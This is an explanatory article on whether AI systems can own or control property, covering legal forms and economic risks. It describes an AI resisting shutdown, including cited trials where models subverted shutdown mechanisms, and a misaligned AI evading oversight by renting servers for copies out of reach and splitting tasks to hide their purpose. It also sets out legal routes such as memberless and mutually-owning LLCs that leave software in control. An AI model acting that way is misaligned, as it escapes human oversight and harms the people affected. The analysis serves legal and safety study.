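# Property ownership by AI systems and the risk that it is used against human interests

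## What does it mean for an AI system to own property?

In law and AI safety, the question of property ownership by AI systems is whether an AI system can hold money, shares, land or other assets, and how people would be affected if it did. Legal writing on AI systems as persons began to grow in the 1980s, according to Novelli, Floridi and Sartor in *AI as Legal Persons*. The question became practical with the arrival of AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as making payments or contracts, with little human direction. The usual objection to letting an AI system own property is that it could use its assets in ways that harm people. The danger is greatest with a misaligned system, which pursues goals its makers or users do not want. Some scholars argue that property would instead make AI systems less dangerous by giving them a stake in peaceful dealings with humans.

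People on both sides use "own" to mean several things, and an AI system can direct a lot of money without owning any of it.

### A bundle of powers

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of powers. Someone who owns a shop building can use it, keep other people out, sell it, give it away, or use it as security for a loan. A person can have some of these powers without the others. A tenant, for example, can use the building and keep strangers out but cannot sell it. A legislature deciding whether an AI system can own property could therefore grant some of these powers and withhold others. It might let the system hold money and pay bills but forbid it to borrow or make gifts.

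Another distinction, between title, control and benefit, matters more for the question of harm. Title is legally recognised ownership. Control is the practical power to decide what is done with an asset, whoever has title. Benefit is the gain from the asset. In many pension funds, different parties have each of these. Trustees have title to the shares, an investment firm decides which ones to buy, and retired workers receive the proceeds.

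Control matters when money is spent, because a payment has the same effect whoever legally owned the money. Title matters afterwards, when someone wants to stop the payments, tax them or recover a loss, because courts and tax offices look first for the owner. Benefit is an odd notion for software, but it makes sense if it means only that the money serves the goal the system is pursuing, for instance by paying for the servers it runs on.

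Only a legal person can hold title to property. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that most legal systems recognise only two kinds, natural persons (human beings) and "juridical" persons such as companies.

The limited liability company, or LLC, is a common business form in the United States. Its owners, called members, set its internal rules largely by agreement. Two sisters who open a bookshop as an LLC can agree that only one of them may order stock. Limited liability means that a company's owners do not pay its debts from their own assets. If the bookshop closes owing 300,000 dollars with 100,000 left in the bank, the creditors share the 100,000 and the sisters keep their houses. In a trust, a trustee holds title to assets and must use them for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose, as when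 a bank holds 50,000 dollars that an aunt left for her nephew's schooling.

### Four ways to direct 100,000 dollars

Suppose an AI agent has 100,000 dollars at its disposal. Who owns the money, and who decides how to spend it, depends on the arrangement.

An AI agent might hold title in its own name. It would have its own bank account, own the money in it and decide how to spend it, and the firm that built the agent would have no claim on the balance. Anyone the agent injured could sue it and collect from the account, but if the account held 100,000 dollars and the loss were 400,000, the other 300,000 would have to come from someone else or go unpaid. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines an AI system that owns property, makes contracts and is liable for its own crimes. It trades shares, and it commits insider trading after calculating that this will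 be profitable even allowing for the risk of detection. When it is caught, the system pays the fines and compensates those who lost money, and its designers are not liable. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), similarly describes AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability.

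The law does not need to change if an AI agent only manages an entity that holds title to the property. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of Andon Market, a gift shop in the city, gave an AI agent called Luna 100,000 dollars, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment.

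The shop's own website tells it otherwise. Andon Market advertises itself there as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and prints a motto over the signature "Luna, Owner". As law, this is wrong. Luna cannot receive a gift or become a tenant, so the money and the lease belong to the people or the company behind the shop. As a description of control it is closer to the truth. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, puts the count at dozens of decisions a day on pricing, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input, with questions going to "the Board" when the agent gets stuck. That is the shop's own account, in reply to sceptics who had asked for logs. Even if it is accurate, the humans can still dismiss their manager. (Some legal scholars think that an LLC could be left with no members at all, and then it is much less clear who would do the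 dismissing.)

Cryptocurrency works differently, because the network that records it does not check anyone's identity. Coins sit at an address on a shared ledger, and anyone who has the address's private key, a secret number, can move them. If someone puts $100,000 worth in a wallet whose key only the agent can use, the agent decides how to spend it. The agent still owns nothing, since title ordinarily stays with the person or company that funded the wallet and set the agent to work, but title is of limited use to an owner without the key. If a court orders the owner to hand the coins over, the owner may be unable to comply. The agent's control has limits, because the key has to be stored somewhere, so whoever runs the server may be able to copy it, and the issuers of some dollar-pegged coins can freeze them. Still, of the arrangements possible today, this one leaves people with the fewest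 ways to take the money back.

Ownership can also become obscure. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses an AI system built to seek funding and pay its own server costs, so that it could run indefinitely with no owner or no identifiable owner. If the agent's 100,000 dollars came from customers over several years, and the person who launched it has died or vanished, a court would have to look for heirs or a business behind it. The paper suggests that legal personhood might fill this gap by giving claimants something to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes a system for registering and policing AI agents, in which an agent with unclear ownership could not register, and one cut off from its human principal would lose its authority once its credential expired. The paper leaves open whether the law should recognise such an agent as a person, and on what conditions.

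Lastly, the agent could work through a human nominee, someone who holds title in her own name but follows another's instructions. The 100,000 dollars are in Maria's bank account, and Maria pays whomever the agent tells her to pay. The bank treats the money as hers. If another person gave it to her on certain conditions, she may owe it to that person, but she cannot owe it to the agent. The agent's position is therefore weaker than that of a human who uses a nominee, because a human can sue if the nominee takes the money, while an AI system has no standing to sue. The agent decides how the money is spent only as long as Maria goes along with it, whether because she is paid, persuaded or afraid.

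### How the law treats AI systems now

The law currently treats AI systems as things that people own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reviews injury claims, copyright and AI safety laws, and concludes that AI systems are objects rather than subjects of the law wherever the law has ruled on the question. An object cannot hold rights or duties. If an AI system causes harm, any legal responsibility falls on a person, as it does when a dog bites someone. Likewise, a user who grew attached to a companion robot could not leave it an inheritance.

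The apparent exceptions are weak. Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a humanoid robot, Sophia, a citizen was a publicity gesture. A Hong Kong investment firm said in 2014 that it had put a computer program on its board, but the program was never legally appointed, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that it was treated as an observer. In the American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, the suit was brought against the casks themselves, which Alexander and colleagues explain was a way to settle claims when the owner was absent or unknown. They also argue that when a river is granted personhood, as New Zealand's Whanganui River was, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and not the water.

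Two bills from 2026 come closer. Argentina's government sent its Senate a company law that would create the "automated company", which elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes as a firm that operates through algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. An Argentine official cited Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands as precedents. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* makes clear that the company, not the program, would hold the rights and assets. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July that the bill required a human administrator, but iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards of AI agents. In August the leader of the governing party's senators announced changes that would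 require humans to answer for the company. The bill was still under debate in the autumn.

A draft bill in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. According to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, the AIC would own property in its own name and an AI agent would manage it. The AIC would still need a member, either a human or another company, whose position would be roughly that of a shareholder. The bill is waiting for the January 2027 legislative session. It would widen what an AI system may control but leave title with a company. Some lawmakers instead want to restrict the legal status of AI systems, and Utah has already declared by statute that they are not persons.

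### Ownership without consciousness

An AI system would not need to have experiences to own property. Companies feel nothing, and they can own land. Kurki makes the same point about contracts. A trading partner needs to be able to rely on the AI system to adjust its behaviour after signing, whether or not it consciously understands the deal. He also treats legal personhood as a bundle of elements, including ownership, so a state could grant some and withhold the rest. Novelli and colleagues give the examples of children, who are legal persons but generally cannot make contracts on their own, and companies, which can make contracts and sue but cannot marry.

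Companies own property without having minds of their own, so an owner need not be conscious. But a company acts through people who do have minds, and the law relies on that. Low, Wan and Wu observe in *The Future of Machines* that the criminal law deters companies through their human directors, managers and employees. An AI system that held title in its own name might have nobody in those roles, so the usual means of controlling owners might not work on it.

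Consciousness can still matter, depending on why the law grants rights. Novelli and colleagues distinguish between making something a legal person because this is useful to humans (an instrumental ground) and because it deserves that status for what it is (a non-instrumental ground). Companies are legal persons on the first ground and human beings on the second. The European Parliament was relying on the first in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" that would make good the damage they caused. A robot can pay damages only if it can own something. Low and colleagues reject even this practical argument, because personhood would put the assets of makers and users beyond the reach of victims.

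The reason for granting an AI system rights affects how easily a state could withdraw them. A legislature can change rights that it grants for convenience, such as those of companies, and courts can hold the people behind a company liable or dissolve it. Rights that a being deserves are much harder to withdraw. According to Alexander and colleagues, these include life, due process, freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience. Property is not on their list, and states tax and confiscate the property of humans too. But an AI system with a right to due process could presumably demand a hearing before anyone took its 100,000 dollars. Alexander and colleagues also deny that legal status granted for convenience leads to the status a being deserves, since companies never become natural persons.

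Alexander and Simon (2026) note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that many of the reasons given for AI rights concern human safety, the coherence of the law and the governance of AI, rather than the welfare of AI systems. So people who agree that today's systems feel nothing can still disagree about whether an AI system should have a bank account.

There are three main positions on whether AI systems should be able to own property. The first is to forbid it. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". The second is to allow it for at least some future systems. Alexander, Simon and Pinard tentatively favour recognising the most human-like of these as natural persons, which would let them own property in their own right. The third, which Delaware's draft bill follows, is to let AI systems direct property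 only through entities that people own, directly or through other companies.

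## How could an AI use property against people?

People who want to forbid AI systems to own property mostly rely on one argument, though few of them set it out step by step. It goes roughly like this:

1. If the law allows it, AI systems will come to own or control substantial assets.
2. Some of those assets will serve ends that conflict with human interests.
3. Money buys effective means to such ends, including computing power, human labour, litigation, lobbying and further companies.
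4. People will often fail to refuse the money, and the threats that restrain human owners will work less well on AI systems.
5. An AI system that can own property is able to do more harm than the same system without that ability.
6. Therefore, allowing AI systems to own property puts people at greater risk.

Premise 2 could come true in three ways. First, a misaligned AI system could buy the means to do harm. Second, AI owners could obey every law and still outcompete people, until people had little economic or political influence left. Third, firms could pursue their own harmful ends by putting assets in the hands of AI systems so that nobody had to pay for the damage. Someone confident that engineers will solve misalignment still has reason to worry about competition and liability.

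The amount of money involved differs too. A misaligned system might need a few million dollars, depending on its plan. AI systems that own property would need a large share of the world's wealth to outcompete people. A firm that wants to escape liability would prefer its AI system to own almost nothing, because victims could then collect very little.

### A misaligned system buys the means to do harm

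The classic legal account of this danger is *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), which uses that name for companies and other legal entities controlled by an algorithm, with no human in control. One of its examples is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program can commit this crime and collect the bitcoin without a company, but it needs an identity to lease a building, open a bank account, sue someone who cheats it, or order goods and have them shipped. Inventing a human being would be fraud, and sooner or later someone would want to meet this person. Forming a company is legal and quick, and companies change their representatives all the time, so the same person doesn't have to keep appearing.

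Suppose a misaligned system controls a company with ten million dollars. Its most important purchase would probably be computing power. It could rent servers to run more copies of itself, out of reach of the people who would otherwise switch it off. The server provider could refuse or cut the company off later, but it sees a customer that pays its bills. The system could also hire people to do what software cannot, such as signing for a delivery or working in a laboratory. Workers could refuse too if they knew what the work was for, but the system could split a job so that no single worker knew its purpose.

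The company could use lawyers to sue a journalist who was investigating it. A judge can throw out a bad claim, but by then the defendant may have paid for months of legal work. The company could also hire lobbyists to oppose a law that made companies name their human controllers, though politicians can turn lobbyists away. It could also register more companies. LoPucki cites a filing fee of 50 dollars in Arizona and a one-hour service in Delaware for 1,000 dollars. The registry is the obvious place to block these registrations, but most American states at the time did not ask who owned the companies they registered.

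Each of these purchases needs a human, or a firm with humans in it, to accept the money. This protects against obvious harm, but much less against a plan that looks like ordinary business, because each seller sees only its own part.

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, terrorism and other harmful activities because he thinks their comparative advantage lies there. An algorithm that rents out bicycles competes with human-run firms on price and service and gains little from having no human in charge. A criminal business gains more, because police can arrest a human leader and the leader's conscience may stop him.

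An algorithmic entity would be more ruthless, LoPucki argues, because it would have no sympathy for anyone unless someone had programmed it to. It would also be harder to deter. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and his friends and relatives can shame him, whereas an algorithm that plans an armed attack risks only the money it spends on the attack. And it could copy itself. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in every one of them would expect one copy to survive. (If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be about 65%. Governments that followed each other's example would lower it.)

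This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not recorded cases, and the assumption that AI systems are simply indifferent to people by default now looks too quick. Current language models learn from human writing, and their developers train them to refuse many harmful requests. But the training does not always hold. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cites more than 100,000 trials by Palisade Research, in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even with explicit instructions not to. That is the worst figure, and it concerns shutdown rather than money, but it makes it hard to be very confident that an AI system holding assets would always do as its makers wished.

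LoPucki's argument also holds if nothing goes wrong in training, because someone could deliberately launch an entity with a harmful goal. He lists terrorism and curiosity among the likely motives. People have, after all, spent a lot of time and money on computer viruses that earned them nothing.

### AI owners outcompete people within the law

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that if the law makes AI systems persons, companies with no humans in them could become the most successful in the world, "lobbying politicians, suing you in court, and there is no human behind." Brakel (2026) quotes this in *Should AIs be people too?* as a succinct statement of the case against AI personhood. The essay's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, co-wrote *The Rights Monster*. Twyman's *I Think, Therefore I Am* paraphrases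 Harari as saying that AI agents differ from rivers and Hindu gods with legal personhood because they can make decisions themselves.

Harari's warning could come true without a crime or even bad intentions. An AI-run company might be better at business, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could hurt people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Firms sell people coffee because they want their money, and people have money mostly because firms need their work. If AI systems do the work, wages disappear and firms start to serve whoever has the money instead. Nobody has to plan this, and a firm that keeps humans in charge on principle may lose to firms that don't.

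Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people can no longer pay for basic needs, though no single AI system is responsible.

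Most of this could happen while humans legally owned everything. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with who does the work and who makes the decisions. They say little about ownership by AI systems, beyond remarking that some may "effectively own themselves". Ownership would still matter, because when humans own the machines, the profits go to at least some humans, who can spend them, give them away or pay tax on them. If the profits belonged to AI systems, people would lose that income as well.

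A small AI fortune could become a large one if it kept growing faster than other wealth. Suppose AI-held assets start at 0.1% of all wealth and grow at 15% a year, while everything else grows at 3%. They would then make up half of all wealth after about 63 years, or after about 30 years if they grew at 30%. In the 15% case, the ratio of AI-held wealth to other wealth starts at 1 to 999 and rises by a factor of 1.15/1.03, or about 1.117, each year, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln(999) / ln(1.15/1.03) years. These growth rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not forecasts.

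| Years | AI-held share at 15% growth | AI-held share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 52% |
| 40 | 7.6% | 92% |
| 63 | 51% | over 99.9% |

If AI-owned wealth grows 15% a year and the rest of the world's wealth grows 3%, very little seems to happen for a generation. After 63 years, the rest of the world's wealth has grown more than sixfold, but its share of the total has fallen from nearly everything to half. People have lost power relative to AI systems without becoming poorer.

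The result depends on AI systems paying no taxes, spending nothing and earning higher returns than everyone else for decades. The last assumption is the least plausible. If the 15% return fell to 3% after 20 years, the AI-held share of wealth would stop at 0.9%, though with a 30% return it would already have reached 9.5%. It is also hard to see how any group of investors could keep beating everyone else by 12 points a year once it held half of all wealth, since there would be too little left to win from others and the whole economy would have to grow at about 9% a year. In the 15% case, an annual tax of about 10.4% on AI-held assets would keep their share at 0.1% indefinitely. Spending at the same rate would have the same effect, so an AI owner that spent that much on lawsuits and campaigns would stop gaining on people, unless the campaigns cut its taxes by enough to cover their cost.

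AI owners would buy the same things as in the misaligned case, but the effects would be more diffuse. Suleyman predicts that AI systems with rights would compete with people for computing power, which is one executive's opinion but follows fairly easily from the economics. AI owners could increasingly do without human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that unions would lose their leverage once employers had AI alternatives. Brakel expects AI systems to go to court against even modest safeguards, such as a duty to label AI-generated content. New companies, each respectable on its own, would extend these effects to more industries.

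One person can achieve little by refusing to deal with AI-run companies. A landlord can turn away one that offers double the rent, but the next landlord will probably accept. Boycotts and strikes work only if people have money to withhold or do work that companies need. Resistance would therefore have to come from governments, through taxes or limits on ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay willing. A state funded by taxes on AI profits rather than by its citizens' labour has less reason to give those citizens a say. AI-run companies could also use their money to shape the rules.

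Hoel and Aguirre take this political worry furthest, concluding that almost any rights for AI systems, including the rights of machine-only corporations, would be a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Hoel (2026), summarising the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that rights exist to free their holder from control, so every right an AI system gains takes some control away from people. Companies have collected many person-like rights over several hundred years, and an AI system that ran a company would inherit them all, including the right to spend money on elections. AI systems are also much easier than companies to mistake for people, and can argue for themselves, so some would use each right to press for the next. If they ever got the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

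"Inherit" is too strong a word for most of the cases lawmakers are now considering. A human chief executive doesn't inherit her company's rights but exercises them for the shareholders, who can dismiss her, and Delaware's draft bill would likewise give each AIC a member. Owning property also does not easily lead to voting rights, since companies have owned land and funded campaigns for generations without gaining the vote. The argument about election spending is the hardest to dismiss, because companies already have the rights it requires and an AI manager could spend the money before any human noticed.

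*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose their influence. That is a lot to assume, because people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for years and could use them to tax AI-held wealth heavily or stop the process altogether. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people may not see this loss of influence coming in time, particularly if growth is high and most of them feel prosperous. The slow start in the table gives some support to that answer.

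### People use AI-held assets to escape liability

An AI system can also be dangerous because it can help its makers avoid responsibility for harm. Brakel compares such a system to a foreign subsidiary. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail if things went wrong.

Suppose a firm puts $1 million into an AI-run company that has a 90% chance of making a $2 million profit and a 10% chance of causing $30 million in damage. The average result for everyone affected, including the firm, is a loss of $1.2 million. The firm can still expect to gain $1.7 million, because the most it can lose is the $1 million it put in. If the damage happens, the victims share that $1 million and bear the other $29 million themselves.

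The sums would be the same for a company with a human manager, because the result comes entirely from limited liability. The AI system changes who could go to prison. LoPucki gives liability avoidance as one of the motives for launching an algorithmic entity. A founder might tell the algorithm only to maximise returns and then give up control. If the algorithm later directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness. In an ordinary company, they could still prosecute the manager who gave the order. Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, expects firms to say "it's not us, it's the AI", according to Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos puede ser catastrófico*.

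*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes companies trying related arguments in court. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbot for months, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. It also argued that it was providing a service, not a product, which would have exempted it from product-liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument. In its answer to a similar suit, OpenAI has since invoked free speech and also described ChatGPT as coming "as is", with no promise of accuracy. These cases are evidence that companies have a motive to avoid liability for their chatbots, though the Florida ruling suggests that courts will not automatically accept their arguments. However, the plaintiffs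 could sue a company that had money. If the chatbot had been a legal person with 1,000 dollars, the company could also have tried arguing that the chatbot was liable instead.

In this version, the AI-run company makes ordinary purchases, such as renting servers and hiring contractors for whatever risky business its founders have in mind. If the company fails, the founders form another. If someone brings a claim against it, its lawyers can prolong the case until the company's account is empty. The founders would do most of the lobbying themselves, presumably for laws that made the AI system legally responsible.

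Suppliers and lenders can protect themselves by refusing to deal with the company unless a human or a solvent firm guarantees its debts. A pedestrian whom the company's delivery robot runs over has no such choice, so legislatures and courts have to protect her. Under Delaware's draft bill, according to Fasken, the member of an AIC would lose limited liability if it failed to keep the company adequately capitalised or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. In the example above, the case would depend on whether 1 million dollars was adequate capital for a business that could do 30 million dollars of damage.

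### How well do the premises hold up?

People partly control whether Premise 1 holds, since a legislature can decline to let AI systems own anything. An AI system that openly asked for property rights might not get them anyway. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that people would probably see such a request as a sign of misaligned goals. But a ban on AI ownership would not stop firms from gradually giving AI systems control of assets, and firms have commercial reasons to do so.

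A supporter of AI ownership could accept premise 2 without finding it very alarming. If most AI systems behaved well, the few that did not would face well-behaved rivals, as well as banks and police forces with AI systems of their own. This reply eases the worry about a lone criminal, but not about gradual disempowerment, in which every owner behaves well by ordinary business standards.

Premise 3 is plainly true, and it is just as true of rich people. Billionaires can already hire large staffs, sue their critics and fund campaigns, and some of them have goals that most people would reject. AI systems raise a separate concern partly because human fortunes tend to break up when owners die and heirs quarrel, and because even very rich people depend on others and can go to jail. An AI owner could keep compounding its wealth for centuries and run a thousand copies of itself. Still, much of the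 danger comes from what money can buy, and a cap on campaign spending would limit both human billionaires and AI-run companies.

LoPucki's claim about deterrence (premise 4) is weaker than it seems. He says that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he distinguishes these from particular means of achieving them, which are mostly what the law tries to deter. A system that needs money for its goal has reason to avoid losing it, so a large enough fine should change its plans. Kurki's imaginary insider trader broke the law because the expected fine was too small, a problem that regulators know well from human traders. Brakel asks whether taking money from an AI system is like fining a person, and nobody knows yet. Fines certainly fail where the damage exceeds all the money in the system's account, or where the system needs the money for only one act.

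Besides fining an AI system, people could switch it off. Hoel claims that giving AI systems rights means losing control of them, which suggests that people would have to give up this option. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems that were natural persons, as long as the suspension was reversible and came with regular safety reviews. If they are right, people would keep some control over AI systems that had rights. But a court order would do little against copies that nobody could find.

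Premise 5 is the most vulnerable because a harmful AI system may not need lawful title to anything. It could keep stolen cryptocurrency in a wallet, or break into other people's computers and use them without paying. Prensa Libre mentions incidents in which swarms of bots hacked companies and even government systems, and hacking requires no property. Shawn Bayern, the legal scholar whose work on LLCs LoPucki builds on, argues that an autonomous system with one willing human collaborator can already do most of what a company would let it do. LoPucki answers that the collaborator is a safeguard, because he can lose his nerve or decide that going on would be wrong, and the police can arrest him. *AI Rights for Human Safety* disagrees with LoPucki and argues that withholding property rights makes violent conflict between humans and AI systems more likely.

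LoPucki is probably right that removing the last human makes things worse, but one human is probably a weak safeguard, as Bayern argues, especially if the AI system can pay well and replace anyone who quits. Lawful ownership helps most with slow, public projects, such as leasing land, employing people for years or building up a fortune, and adds little to theft or sabotage. A ban on AI ownership would therefore do more to prevent AI systems from slowly outcompeting people than to stop them from committing crimes, and it would not affect a system that had found a person willing to hold property for it.

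## Can an AI control property today without owning it in law?

A person who holds property for an AI system can change her mind or keep the money. The system would be more secure if it ran a company that no human controlled, and some legal scholars think American law already allows this. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC that has no members and acts on the decisions of a computer program. The LLC has title to the property, as any company would, and the program controls it. (The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had imagined something similar in 1986, a corporation that buys back all its own shares and ends up with no owner.)

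### An LLC with no members

The plan relies on the operating agreement, the private contract that sets an LLC's internal rules. This agreement can make the company's actions depend on a program's output. Bayern observes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that some firms already do this to a small extent when they pay their owners by a formula that only software ever calculates.

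Suppose a founder wants a program to run an online storage business with 100,000 dollars. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out steps that she could follow:

1. She files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever the program determines, within any limits she writes in.
3. She transfers the money to the LLC, along with the computers that run the program and any rights in its code.
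4. She withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, and the program determines when it does so. The founder could by default rewrite the agreement while she was the sole member, but she no longer can. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. Even a simple script that resells storage would work, as long as a court can verify its output.

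The first three steps are fairly ordinary, but the fourth is disputed. More than twenty states base their LLC statutes on a model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under its section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the founder can change or remove in the operating agreement, because the act lists the rules an agreement cannot override and the 90-day limit is not on the list. In New York, section 701(a)(4) of the LLC law gives a memberless company 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

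Legislatures had ordinary reasons to allow companies without members. A couple might put the family's assets in an LLC and provide that, after both have died, any child who meets some condition has thirty days to become a member. The company may have no members during those thirty days, and closing it would help nobody. Lawyers also like to form "shelf" companies in advance and find members for them later. Virginia's statute lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default time limit for adding a first member.

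Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer argues that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC in New York, because the state defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also argues that the uniform act requires members or managers to run the company, and that courts would not recognise an LLC with neither. More generally, he thinks judges would refuse to read a business statute so literally that it gave software the powers of a person.

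Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute expressly provides for a period without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one of the two classes, whoever actually runs it. He adds that dissolution would not end the company at once. A dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone, not necessarily a member, winds up its affairs, which can take years.

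Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. His examples of lawful memberless companies are less convincing, because in each of them people expect a member to join. New York's "other period" is meant for finding a new member, and a founder who set it at a thousand years would be using it to avoid ever having one. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable, even though his own warnings about algorithmic entities would be stronger if Bayern were right. Winding up is also a poor substitute for normal business, since its purpose is to pay the company's debts and distribute what remains. Bayern (2016) notes in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that the uniform act shares distributions among current and former members unless the agreement provides otherwise. The founder who had left might therefore have a claim to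 the money.

It is unclear whether judges would tolerate an LLC run by an AI. Bayern imagines that a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the LLC and sue. He asks what wrong they have suffered and what a court would achieve by dissolving the LLC. The seller can hardly take back the house and keep the price too. If the LLC ran an online service instead, it might have made millions of small deals before anyone complained, and undoing them would hurt innocent customers.

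A judge could presumably leave past deals alone, though, and appoint a human to sell the house and pay the creditors. In this example, a neighbour would struggle to bring the case, but an unpaid creditor or a state attorney general would have an easier time. When Bayern wrote this in 2019, he expected no firm answers until such companies existed, so both sides were predicting what courts would do.

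### Two LLCs that own each other

Another of Bayern's methods avoids the argument about memberless companies. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program. She makes B a member of A and A a member of B, then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so neither the 90-day period nor New York's 180-day period starts to run.

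The method works because LLC statutes let a "person" be a member and define persons to include companies. Corporate law is stricter. Under section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation statute, for example, shares in a parent company carry no votes if a subsidiary it controls holds them. Typical LLC statutes have no such rule, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because the operating agreement gives the program every decision. LoPucki accepts this version, which he calls a "dyad", and thinks it is probably possible in all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

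The pair is also hard to break up from the inside. A member of an LLC can normally ask a court to dissolve it, for instance when it can no longer do business as its agreement requires. But A's only member is B, which follows the same program as A, so A has no dissatisfied owner to make the request.

Founders could get much the same result with human members who have no power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members whom the founder picks more or less at random and pays a small sum to join. The agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote no, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. A simpler version has four sympathisers who can interfere with the program only if all four agree, and who sign contracts not to try. Courts can dissolve deadlocked companies but rarely do. These arrangements satisfy any rule that an LLC must have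 human members, so a legislature that wanted people in charge would have to require that the members have real powers.

Corporations seem harder for a program to control because they usually have boards of human directors. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, treats it as settled that corporate managers must be natural persons, whereas other kinds of firm may have companies as managers. LoPucki tested this in Delaware, where the statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or the company's founding certificate. In 2016 he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate says that it has no board and is managed by an LLC, and the state granted the charter. No AI system was involved, and the state's acceptance of the filing does not establish that a court would uphold the arrangement.

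Other countries' laws are less permissive. LoPucki examined the business form most open to algorithmic control in each of eight jurisdictions. All eight required a member or shareholder, so none allowed an LLC to start without members. The table gives his findings as of 2018, from most to least open.

| Business form | Ban on circular ownership? | Who learns the owners' names? | Humans it must have |
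|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | Nobody | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | Weak | The public | None |
| UK company | Yes | The public | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | The government (founding owners only) | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | The public | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | The government | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | The government | Two designated partners |
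| Swiss LLC | Yes | The public | One managing director |

LoPucki thinks a requirement for a human director is often not a serious obstacle. In most of these places the owners can dismiss the director at will, and firms advertise directors for hire. The exceptions are Switzerland, where the managing directors cannot give up overall management of the company, and China, where a supervisor serves a three-year term and can inspect the accounts. The German legal debate about companies without members goes back to a 1915 article. According to Bayern, Burri and colleagues in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, the prevailing view is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

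### Why one permissive jurisdiction may be enough

Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state where a company is registered governs its internal organisation, including who its members are, who can act for it and when it dissolves. A founder can therefore register in a state with lax rules and do business everywhere else, so strict rules in most states would not matter much.

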